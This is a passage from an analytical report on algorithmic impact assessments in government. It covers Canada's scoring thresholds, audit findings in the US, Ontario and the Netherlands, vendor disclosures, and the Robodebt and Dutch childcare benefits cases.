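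Because the questionnaire adds up points, no single answer can set the level, and the total can hide a severe risk in one area. A project with the maximum score for impact and zero everywhere else would get 31%, or Level II, although the Secretariat describes Level IV decisions as likely to have very high, irreversible and perpetual effects. The gap would be smaller in practice because no real project would score zero everywhere else.

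### How one point can remove a safeguard

The department can also earn up to 77 mitigation points from 41 questions. Four questions on consultation are worth 10 points, and 37 on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are worth 67. The software takes 15% off the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose the housing benefit model in the earlier invented example belongs to a Canadian agency and gets 90 of 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts it at Level III. To get a deduction, the agency needs 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so 61 points earn no deduction. With 62, the agency gets the full 15% deduction, or 13.5 points. The score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the model moves to Level II.

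The same thing can happen to any project with a risk score between about 86 and 99. A project that earns the deduction needs a risk score of about 150 out of 169 to stay at Level IV.

Appendix C of the directive sets the safeguards for each level. The table shows the main safeguards in the revision the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat drafted in November 2024.

| Safeguard | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
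|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
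| Explanation | General explanation online | Also an individual explanation with each refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | Basic use of the system | Basic use of the system | Recurring, with technical content | Recurring, with technical content |

The main safeguard lost in moving from Level III to Level II is the requirement that a staff member make the final decision. Level III also requires staff to review the software's recommendations for accuracy. At Level II, the housing agency could let the model choose which households to investigate without an official approving each case. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text made the same distinction between the two levels.

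Level III needs approval from the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, while at Level II under the draft, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program can approve the launch. That assistant deputy minister is normally also responsible for the assessment. At Level II, staff don't need recurring technical training, and public notices don't have to direct people to the published explanation. The requirements for peer review, individual explanations and analysis of effects on different groups are the same at both levels.

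The deduction is defensible because a carefully managed project is less risky than a neglected one, and the prospect of a lower level gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early. But the deduction depends only on the total number of mitigation points, so a department can miss 15 of them and still qualify, whether it lost them on bias testing or on publishing its documents. The directive separately requires a process for bias testing at every level, but a department that violates this requirement can still receive the deduction.

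Many of the mitigation questions are also about record-keeping. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the questions as revised that spring. Seven of its 19 numbered questions on procedural fairness concern the audit trail. A good audit trail helps an investigator reconstruct a wrong decision, but it doesn't make the model less likely to produce one. An agency could therefore be allowed to make final decisions without human involvement partly because it keeps good records.

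At the design stage, many mitigation questions are about what the department will do, such as whether it will test its data for bias. The first score therefore depends partly on promises. The department has to answer the same questions again before launch, this time about whether it has done the work.

### Who checks the score

For a project at Level II or above, the peer reviewer is the main outside check on the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat expects reviewers to have at least five years of relevant experience, although a department can accept a combination of education and experience. Reviewers can come from another public body, a university, a civil society group or a contractor. The Secretariat advises departments to choose reviewers from outside their own staff and to allow one to three months for the review.

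In the housing example, a reviewer using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* might find that the agency had claimed mitigation points for a test plan it never wrote. If the agency lost one of its 62 mitigation points, the model would return to Level III and a human would again have to make the decision.

But reviewers can only correct the scores of projects they review, and Level I projects don't need a review. If a department's mistakes put a Level II project at 25% or below, the project is exempt from the review that might have found them. The responsible official still has to approve the assessment, and the public can read it, but neither has to compare the answers with the project's documents. Requiring a short outside check of every Level I score would close this gap without a full peer review.

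The Secretariat's instructions tell departments to be ready to supply documents "upon request," but departments don't have to send proof with each answer.

### When nobody knows the answer

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should "select the lowest score option." This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when the question is about risk. For example, a team that doesn't know whether a decision's effects will last weeks or years would pick the option for brief effects.

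This can change the level. If the housing agency couldn't answer risk questions worth six of its 90 points, it would score 84, just under 50%. Even without any mitigation, its model would drop to Level II because the agency knew less about it.

Teams are likely to lack information at the design stage, before they have settled on data or a model. The gap may persist when an agency buys a product and the vendor doesn't disclose the details of its training data. A safer rule would give unknown risks the highest score, so that departments had a reason to find out. Some early designs would then get higher risk levels than they deserved, but the second assessment could lower those before launch.

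The 2025 revision addresses part of the problem by letting departments answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the people served and whether the data contain biases that could lead to discrimination. Departments that choose this answer must explain why. The explanation gives a reviewer or an outside reader something to follow up, which a guess at the lowest-scoring answer would not.

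### What the answers can reveal

The decision area has only one scored question, worth up to 8 points. In the 2025 text, departments describe the decision and then check every category it belongs to. The eight options include health services, social assistance, immigration and border access, licensing, employment and "other." Having eight options and a maximum of 8 points suggests that each option is worth one point. If so, the score would reflect how many categories a decision falls into, not how serious it is, and refusing someone asylum could add the same single point as refusing someone a fishing license.

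The impact questions make up for much of this. They cover whether the software decides alone or assists an official, whether the task needs judgment and how long the effects last. Departments rate each type of effect, such as that on people's health, on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact." They have to explain each rating, but one careful team could rate the effect of a suspended payment as moderate and another could rate it as high. The questionnaire combines the ratings consistently, but this doesn't make them more accurate.

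The questionnaire is best at showing a team what work it hasn't done. The team may discover that it has no legal authority for the project, no way for people to challenge a decision, or no plan for an outage. It also has to report whether it has checked for proxies, which are seemingly neutral variables, such as postal code, that track a protected characteristic, such as race. If it hasn't checked, it has to explain why. Questions like these can prompt a manager to order a test that nobody had planned.

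The questions can also bring out harms that the team is already partly aware of. Departments must report whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have criticized the existing service, which groups the system will harm most, and what happens to people it wrongly includes or overlooks. For a fraud model, an honest answer to the last question would have to mention innocent people who lose money during an investigation.

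The form cannot reveal a faulty pattern that nobody has measured, such as the housing model's bias against people with irregular working hours. Working hours are not a protected characteristic, so even an honest check for proxies could miss this bias. Programming errors are just as hard to detect, because the team answers based on how it thinks the software works. The questionnaire also covers whether staff receive training on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, but the answer doesn't show how often trained staff disagree with the software.

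The form sets no limit on how large a disparity can be, even when a department has measured one. On the 2025 form, the department reports whether its system performs differently for different groups and, if so, whether the difference is "justified." It can answer yes, describe its reasons and proceed. A single limit for all programs would be hard to set, since an error that is acceptable in sorting mail could be intolerable in suspending benefits. But each department could set a limit for its own system before seeing the results.

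Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive in government, told a House of Commons committee that people putting it into practice wanted to know what standard they had to meet. "Unfortunately, that wasn't developed," Casovan said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

### A score or a discussion

A scored form still has advantages. Its consequences are automatic, so a manager who gets an inconvenient level has to change the answers or the project, and can't simply argue that the software isn't a principal basis for a decision. Anyone inside or outside the department can check the arithmetic. The form is also quick to fill in. An earlier online version, with around 80 questions, had an estimated completion time of at least 35 minutes, although gathering the information would take much longer. The code is open source, so other governments can adapt it.

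Departments post their results on the Open Government Portal in a common format, as documents and data files, so a researcher could collect every answer to the same question and look for departments whose answers seem implausible. This comparison would be much harder with narrative reports.

Yet outsiders may learn little from the score alone. Kaye describes how Canadian immigration lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a work permit tool sorted applicants. They learned this from an analysis of the tool's effects on different groups, a document separate from the assessment and of a kind the immigration department had rarely released. The assessments were already the lawyers' main public source on these systems, but the useful detail was in the supporting analysis.

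The Dutch FRAIA instead relies on guided discussion, with no points total that determines what happens next. If nobody knows how long a decision's effects will last, the group can stop and find out, whereas a Canadian team may enter the lowest score and move on. A caseworker can also raise a risk that the form's designers never considered. In the housing example, someone who had worked on the old investigations might remember that they focused on people with irregular hours.

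But a discussion depends heavily on who attends. The same flaw can go unnoticed if the caseworker isn't invited or a senior manager dominates the meeting. Two agencies may reach different conclusions about similar systems, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which was right. A discussion by itself also doesn't give anyone the power to require an outside review or a human decision.

A department could combine the two formats by first holding an open discussion to find out which risks need testing, then using the results to fill in the form. Canada already recommends a team with mixed expertise. Officials told Kaye that this had improved the assessments, because the IT departments that often ran the early ones could lack the necessary legal and social knowledge. The score would then set the minimum safeguards, and the department could add others based on the discussion. This would take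 more staff time, but less than repairing a benefit system after it has sent out thousands of wrong decisions.

### How the reviews have changed the tool

The questionnaire has almost doubled in length. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, written when the directive was still a proposal, had around 57 questions. The questionnaire had 85 by late 2024, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and now has 106. The first review of the directive, in 2020–21, tightened the rules on transparency and quality, and the second produced guidance on how to interpret them.

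Before the third review, in 2022–23, the directive didn't specify when a peer review should take place or require departments to publish anything about it, according to Bitar, Hall and Deshaies in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. The deadline for releasing the assessment was also unclear. Since the 2023 amendments, departments have had to publish the assessment and information about the peer review before launch. The third review also extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, required bias tests of the model as well as the data, and added questions about why a department wants to automate.

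Enforcement was light in those years. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the policy at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, noted that the department had not yet disciplined anyone under the directive. According to the Secretariat's *WWHR Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review*, people consulted on the third review wanted better assessments and stronger oversight, and asked the government to examine whether the existing requirements worked.

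The fourth review, which began in 2024, took up the first two requests. It proposed that the responsible official approve each assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview. The review also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. The summaries would show whether departments followed the rules. It is harder to tell whether the assessments missed anything, but the records of complaints and overrides could help if someone compared them with the original answers.

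The Secretariat also recommended no longer letting departments publish a system's specifications in an academic journal in place of a peer review, because a journal was unlikely to examine the full range of technical and ethical issues. It proposed dropping the requirements to release source code and, at Levels III and IV, to publish a description of the training data. These two changes would leave outside experts with less to check.

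Most of the new questions were about people whom earlier versions could overlook. They covered proxies for protected characteristics, performance for people with different disabilities, and the effects of being wrongly included or missed. In the fall of 2024, the Secretariat proposed that departments state whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. The spring 2025 text omits this question but still includes questions on alternatives, trade-offs and the consequences of not deploying the system. A department therefore has to describe the benefits and risks but does not have to conclude that the benefits are greater. Even a system with the maximum score can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

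## Whether the answers rest on evidence

Agencies often cannot show what testing supports their answers. In 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reviewed five of the agency's high-impact AI use cases and found testing documents for only one. Auditors in Ontario found that a ministry had accepted a vendor's tests of a face-matching system on 214 people, although the vendor had called that group too small. When test evidence is missing or weak, an official has no good way to check a reassuring answer, though these gaps do not prove that the systems are faulty.

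Some answers need no test; a legal opinion, for example, is enough to show that a department has authority for a project. But a claim that a system is accurate, or that it works equally well for everyone, depends on measurement. To judge the claim, a reader has to know which cases the testers used, what they measured and what result they got. If a vendor tested only clear photographs, a truthful report of 90% accuracy would be a poor guide to how the system handles blurred ones.

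### Missing records in American agencies

TIGTA issued its report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The reviewers interviewed IRS program managers and data scientists and looked at the documentation in the agency's AI impact assessments. Documents for one case set out numerous testing procedures, but the other four cases had no testing documentation, according to Bracken's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

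IRS managers told the reviewers that staff had checked the data and whether it suited the task. The managers accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made written procedures a priority.

The managers may well be right that the checks took place. Data scientists usually examine their data while they build a model, and the results can stay in a notebook or code that never reaches the assessment. The IRS could support the managers' claim by rerunning the checks and attaching the output. Otherwise the official who signs the assessment has to take the team's word, and a reviewer can't see what the team left out. For instance, a team could search carefully for missing values but never compare error rates between groups of taxpayers.

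Employees who left the IRS research group may have taken with them whatever they knew about undocumented checks. When the agency retrains a model, their successors may have no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the IRS, let alone for the whole government. But OMB's memorandum requires the agency to test before deployment, and the IRS's AI governance policy calls for processes to document AI uses and for independent reviews of all high-impact ones. Without test records, an independent reviewer has little to check the answers against.

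IRS management said it had already acted on TIGTA's recommendation to standardize and document its data checks. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026," about seven months after OMB's deadline, so some of those systems were running without a finished assessment in September. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, also reported that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. Completing the assessments by November would not fix the problem TIGTA found unless they include test results.

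Records are also of limited use if the measurements are poor. According to Bramwell's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (2026), TIGTA considered the IRS's chatbot performance data unreliable, which made it hard for the IRS to tell whether the chatbots worked. The IRS has better evidence for the models that select tax returns for audit, because the results of completed examinations can show how often the selected returns had errors. A 2025 TIGTA audit dealt with using those results to evaluate the models. The IRS would also have to examine some returns at random to learn what the models overlook.

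The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in every compliance field by April 2026, but its inspector general found insufficient risk management for the AI chat tools its staff use, FedScoop reported. The inspector general also found that leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their oversight decisions, and recommended a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns, which could prevent harm to patients. The compliance fields may not have covered the chat tools, because they applied only to uses the department itself had rated as high-impact.

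Auditors found that the Agriculture Department relied on annual self-reporting to track about 84 AI uses. They warned that this can create "a false sense of security," according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. The warning was about an incomplete list of systems, but a manager who receives only self-reported test results has much the same problem. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends that the department carry out a risk assessment and a system impact analysis before it allows any AI on its network.

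### A face-matching system tested on 214 people

Ontario's AI directive requires ministries to choose systems trained and tested on representative data. For each proposed project, a ministry assesses the risks and completes an "AI Workbook," which a committee of executives reviews. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) compared the directive's requirements with the evidence for a system that the province had already bought.

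The system, called the Document Verification Service, is meant to let people prove their identity online before they use government services. A user takes a live video, smiling or moving their face on request, and the software checks that they are a real person and who they claim to be. The province expects to eventually use it for social assistance and health programs, so a wrongful rejection could delay someone's benefits.

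The ministry relied on two test reports from the vendor. For the first, from November 2022, the vendor tested 214 people and acknowledged that the group was "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The second, from February 2023, covered the part of the software that detects attempts to fool the camera. The vendor tested that part only on people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry also had little insight into how the proprietary software reached its decisions.

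The ministry did not challenge any of this. When the auditors finished in November 2025, it had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch. The vendor had written down the problem with the sample, so noticing it took no statistical skill. A ministry can attach the test report that an assessment form requires without anyone deciding whether the test was good enough.

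The auditors did not establish that the system rejects any group more often than another. The ministry has since told them that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with diverse users and offering alternatives such as in-person service. The auditors had not yet verified those changes when they published their report in May 2026.

### What 214 testers can reveal

A test of 214 people is large enough to expose a fault that occurs across all users. If the system wrongly rejected 5% of users, the vendor would expect to see about 11 wrongful rejections and would almost certainly see at least one. The test is much less likely to reveal a fault that affects only a small group.

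Suppose a group makes up 5% of the testers, or about 11 people, and the system fails for 5% of people in that group. If the results are independent, the chance that all 11 pass is 0.95^11, or 57%, so the test has only a 43% chance of showing even one failure. If all 11 pass, the vendor could honestly report that it had found no errors in that group.

The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure for groups of different sizes in a test of 214 people.

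| Group's share of the testers | People tested | If the system fails 1% of the group | If it fails 5% | If it fails 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 5% | 11 | 10% | 43% | 91% |
| 20% | 43 | 35% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 214 | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If no failures occur in a test of 11 people, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24% by the usual 95% standard. A single failure would also be inconclusive, because the cause might be bad lighting rather than the person's face.

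The vendor would need to test 59 people from the group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a 5% failure rate. If the group made up 5% of the population and the sample mirrored the population, the vendor would have to test about 1,180 people in all. Recruiting 59 people from each group the agency is worried about would be cheaper. Showing that the system treats two groups differently takes more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 5%, the vendor would need roughly 280 people from each group.

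Governments use such systems on large populations. If a million people registered and 5% of them belonged to the group, a 5% failure rate would mean wrongly rejecting 2,500 people. The Ontario test may have been weaker than this example suggests, because the vendor acknowledged that its sample was not representative. Some groups may have had far fewer than 11 members in it, or none.

A yes-or-no question about bias testing can get the same answer whether the test included 11 members of a group or 1,100. An agency could fix this by asking how many people in each group were tested and how many failures there were among them. A reviewer could then do the calculation in a few minutes.

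### Medical notes with known errors

The Ontario auditors also examined how the province approved "AI scribes," which listen to medical appointments and draft the notes. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, chose 20 vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy, though they could still buy from others. This was an evaluation of bids, not an AIA, but it is a rare case in which evaluators tested every system the same way before approving it.

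Supply Ontario gave each vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The vendors ran the recordings through their systems and sent back the notes, and medical professionals judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. They found errors in the notes from all 20 systems that Supply Ontario later approved.

| Error | Approved systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording | 17 |
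| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or suggestions for treatment | 9 |
| Missed mental health details in both recordings | 6 |

Some of the invented details could have affected a patient's care. Systems added referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. They also wrote that "no masses" had been found, although the doctor and patient had not discussed masses.

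Two recordings cannot show how often a system makes such mistakes in real appointments. A scribe that makes an error in 10% of appointments would make no errors on either recording 81% of the time. But the evaluators used only two recordings and still found errors in every approved system, which suggests that errors were common at the time, at least in conversations like these.

The test results carried little weight in the decision. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scored stage, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159.

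| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of the approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Outside audit of security controls | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A vendor needed 371 points for approval, and no criterion had a minimum score. The security criteria were worth 93 points in total. A vendor that scored zero for security, accuracy and bias controls could still have earned up to 407 points, 36 more than it needed.

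Five of the 20 approved vendors also did not submit threat or privacy assessments, and 11 submitted no outside security audit or certification. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents, and Supply Ontario largely relied on those declarations. It asked vendors to describe their controls for bias but did not ask for test results. Evaluators did not watch vendors produce their sample notes. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version.

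Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave them enough. That argument is weak because no one checked the mandatory requirements in the first stage, when vendors only attested to their own compliance. One requirement was that the system produce comprehensive notes, but in the evaluators' own later test, 17 of the approved systems left out key details.

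The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and to require results from bias tests. A minimum score would probably help more than a heavier weight. Even if accuracy were worth 40 points, a vendor could offset a poor accuracy score with points for having its headquarters in Ontario. Canadian federal departments can similarly offset a missing bias test with mitigation points for good record-keeping. With a minimum score, a vendor whose system records the wrong drug would have to fix that problem before it could qualify.

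For now, the main safeguard is the doctor's review of the notes. OntarioMD, which helped evaluate the bids, has guidelines telling doctors to do this review, but the scribes don't have to make them confirm it. In England, the health service told its organizations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered with the medical device regulator as Class I devices. Manufacturers generally certify their own products in this class, which is the lowest risk, so the English rule also depends partly on vendors' own claims.

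### What vendors disclose

An agency that buys a system often has to rely on what the vendor provides to answer questions about the system's accuracy and training data. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors write on the "FactSheet", a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments. The researchers read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who work for vendors or public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers independently on a three-point scale, then settled their disagreements.

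In 21 of the 39 FactSheets, the vendor reported no performance results, though 18 of the 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some of the other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing." None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer couldn't use them to compare two products.

Vendors gave just as little detail about their training data. The researchers gave 22 vendors the lowest score, including one that had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them. Vendors were much better at explaining what their product was for, and 16 received the top score for this. Some answered the question about performance with figures on time saved, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report. Those figures might be useful to a city deciding whether to buy,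 but they don't measure whether the reports are accurate.

Vendors had reasons for writing so little. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets, and vendors told the researchers that competitors could use public records requests to get anything they send to a government. Many vendors also build their products on another company's general-purpose model and don't know what data that company used. A stricter question would not get a better answer from them, so the agency would have to ask the original developer or test the product itself.

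The FactSheet is voluntary and mostly public, so a government might get better results by making confidential test reports a condition of the contract. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory self-reporting has similar limits, but they did not study it. They also found the form useful in a way its scores don't capture. Officials used vague answers as a starting point for further questions, and one described a vendor that gave imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers recommend keeping the form for such conversations and getting evidence of quality from other sources, such as independent audits, pilots and tests.

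### Nine algorithms under audit

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were already using. It checked each one against basic requirements on governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT security. The agencies had to show how they controlled the systems in practice, so this was a stricter test than counting completed forms. Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements.

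The police used one of the six to predict where and when incidents were more likely, and they did not check it for bias. The national office for identity data had an algorithm that judged the quality of passport photos. An outside supplier developed and ran it, and the office could not check for itself whether the judgments were correct. Ontario's identity check was similar, because there too a public body depended on a supplier's face software and could not tell whether it worked for everyone.

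The auditors selected the nine algorithms, so the two-thirds failure rate is not an estimate for the whole Dutch government. A missed requirement is also not itself a failure of the algorithm, since a police model that nobody has checked for bias might be unbiased. Three algorithms passed, which makes it hard for other agencies to argue that the requirements are unrealistic.

The most direct evidence on AIAs would come from comparing many published assessments with the test records behind them. Canada's assessments are the obvious candidates, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The audits in the United States, Ontario and the Netherlands are the closest substitute, but each covers only a few systems.

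### Improvements that leave no test record

Defenders of AIAs can reply that test records are the wrong measure of an assessment's value, much of which may come from the discussion it requires early in a project. A team that has to list who could be harmed might drop a variable, add an appeal process or decide to leave the final decision to a caseworker. An auditor who looked only for test records would miss these changes, because none of them requires a test.

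*Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, a 2023 classroom study by Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari, who later worked on the vendor study, found preliminary evidence that completing an assessment influenced how students saw an AI system's risks and the responsibility of AI experts for dealing with harm. The study gave 38 students roles such as product manager or machine learning scientist, had teams complete one of three existing assessments for an imagined generative AI system, and compared the students' answers before and after the exercise. The students also doubted whether the assessments could foresee and prevent harm in practice. Because the systems were imaginary, the study could not test whether the students had identified the real risks, and they worked without the pressure of a launch date.

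The reply is plausible for design choices, but it doesn't help much with claims about performance. A good discussion might lead the team behind the invented housing benefit model to suspect a bias, but only a test could confirm it. If the team then changed the model, it would need a second test to see whether that worked, because removing a variable can leave its proxies in place.

If assessments do improve designs, agencies could show it without much extra work. Canadian departments already answer the questionnaire twice but have to publish only the final version. Publishing both would let outsiders see what changed. Each change would need a short note giving the reason, since a team might have dropped a feature to save money or because a lawyer objected, rather than because of the assessment. For changes meant to make a model more accurate or fairer, the department could run the old and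 new versions on the same past cases and report the difference.

A before-and-after comparison would not show whether the team would have made the same changes without the form. A government could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning project teams to complete the assessment either at the concept stage or just before launch, then having independent testers examine all the designs. It could also give assessment teams systems with flaws planted by testers and count how many the teams found. Planted flaws would be easier to score than real ones but might also be easier to spot, so the result would probably be an upper limit on what the same teams would find in their own projects.

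## Failures of systems that were never assessed

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A Dutch fraud model gave childcare benefit applicants a higher risk score if they were not Dutch citizens. Both began before their governments required an impact assessment, as did three smaller systems in Rotterdam, in Sweden and at the Dutch student grant agency. These cases show the need for a check before launch, but they are not cases in which such a check failed. The student grant agency is a partial exception, because it kept its system for five years after an assessment became compulsory.

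Inquiries and audits have established much of what went wrong in these systems, so we can ask whether a form like Canada's would have revealed the problems.

### How income averaging produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry. Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in those two weeks. Robodebt instead took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and treated the result as their earnings in each two-week period.

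Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half, when she earns nothing. Her income for the year is $20,800, an average of $800 a fortnight.

| | Using her real income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | $0 | $800 |
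| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $1,950 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $4,550 |

She reported her income honestly and received the right amount, but the calculation produces a debt of $4,550. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns $800 every fortnight, but it goes wrong for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. It shifts their wages from working months into months on the benefit, which can lower the calculated entitlement but never raise it.

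The woman could clear her debt by producing payslips. But a notice sent in 2016 could be about wages from 2010, and many people don't keep payslips for six years.

### The legal warnings about Robodebt

The government had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began. In June 2014, the Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features in an internal minute that did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked for legal advice. In November 2014 its advisers wrote that averaging "did not accord with legislation," according to the legal magazine LSJ. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time.

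More warnings followed the launch. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous appeals and several oversight agencies held inquiries, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator.

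The New Daily (2023) reported that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. The government had wrongly recovered an average of nearly A$2,000 per person. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," a finding Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal and little thought for its effects on welfare recipients. She also described "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis, in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to the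 Goulburn Post, the commission found that one minister had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right.

Outside watchdogs did not stop the scheme either. The commission's report contains damning comments on the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).

Australia did not require an AIA at any point while Robodebt was running. The legal advice of November 2014 was the nearest thing to an assessment before launch. It addressed only one of the questions an AIA would cover, and although its answer was correct, nobody acted on it.

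### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government, through its tax office, reimburses parents for part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax office used a model to score each application for the risk that it contained inaccurate information, and used the scores to decide which applications to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes this as a system that helped officials make decisions, with a human still involved.

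The model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a factor. DutchNews.nl (2021), citing Amnesty's research, reported that applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher risk scores. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have seen the problem without a statistical test. An honest team filling in Canada's form would have had to disclose the factor. But the people who built the model had chosen it themselves, so the form would have helped only if someone else had read the answer and objected.

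According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the tax office's risk model would select people of foreign descent were 8.39 times those for other people in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. At the 2018 ratio, if the model had selected 1% of other applicants, it would have selected about 5.5% of those of foreign descent.

The gap was even larger in the tax office's investigations of suspected organized fraud, which did not depend on the model's score. The odds ratio there was 16.1 in 2014. It was about 7 for decisions that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. If the office had assessed only the model, it could have removed nationality from the scores while its investigators continued to single out the same families.

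The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each. Appeals did not fix this, because the highest administrative court upheld rulings against the parents. The head of the data protection authority later accused the court of discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

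The first people to report the discrimination worked in childcare. A daycare center in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven found that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reports that both organizations went to the data protection authority, which opened an investigation, and that the news outlets RTL Nieuws and Trouw made the story public in May 2019.

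The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That November, the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for breaking data protection law (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tax office had already stopped using its data on dual nationality in the model and had deleted the data by mid-2020.

The model was in use by 2014, four years before the GDPR's assessment duty took effect. An assessment in 2018 might have shortened the scandal, but it would have come too late to count as catching the failure.

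### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate for fraud. The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and began using it in 2017. Its 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists. Some people it flagged only had to send in documents, such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

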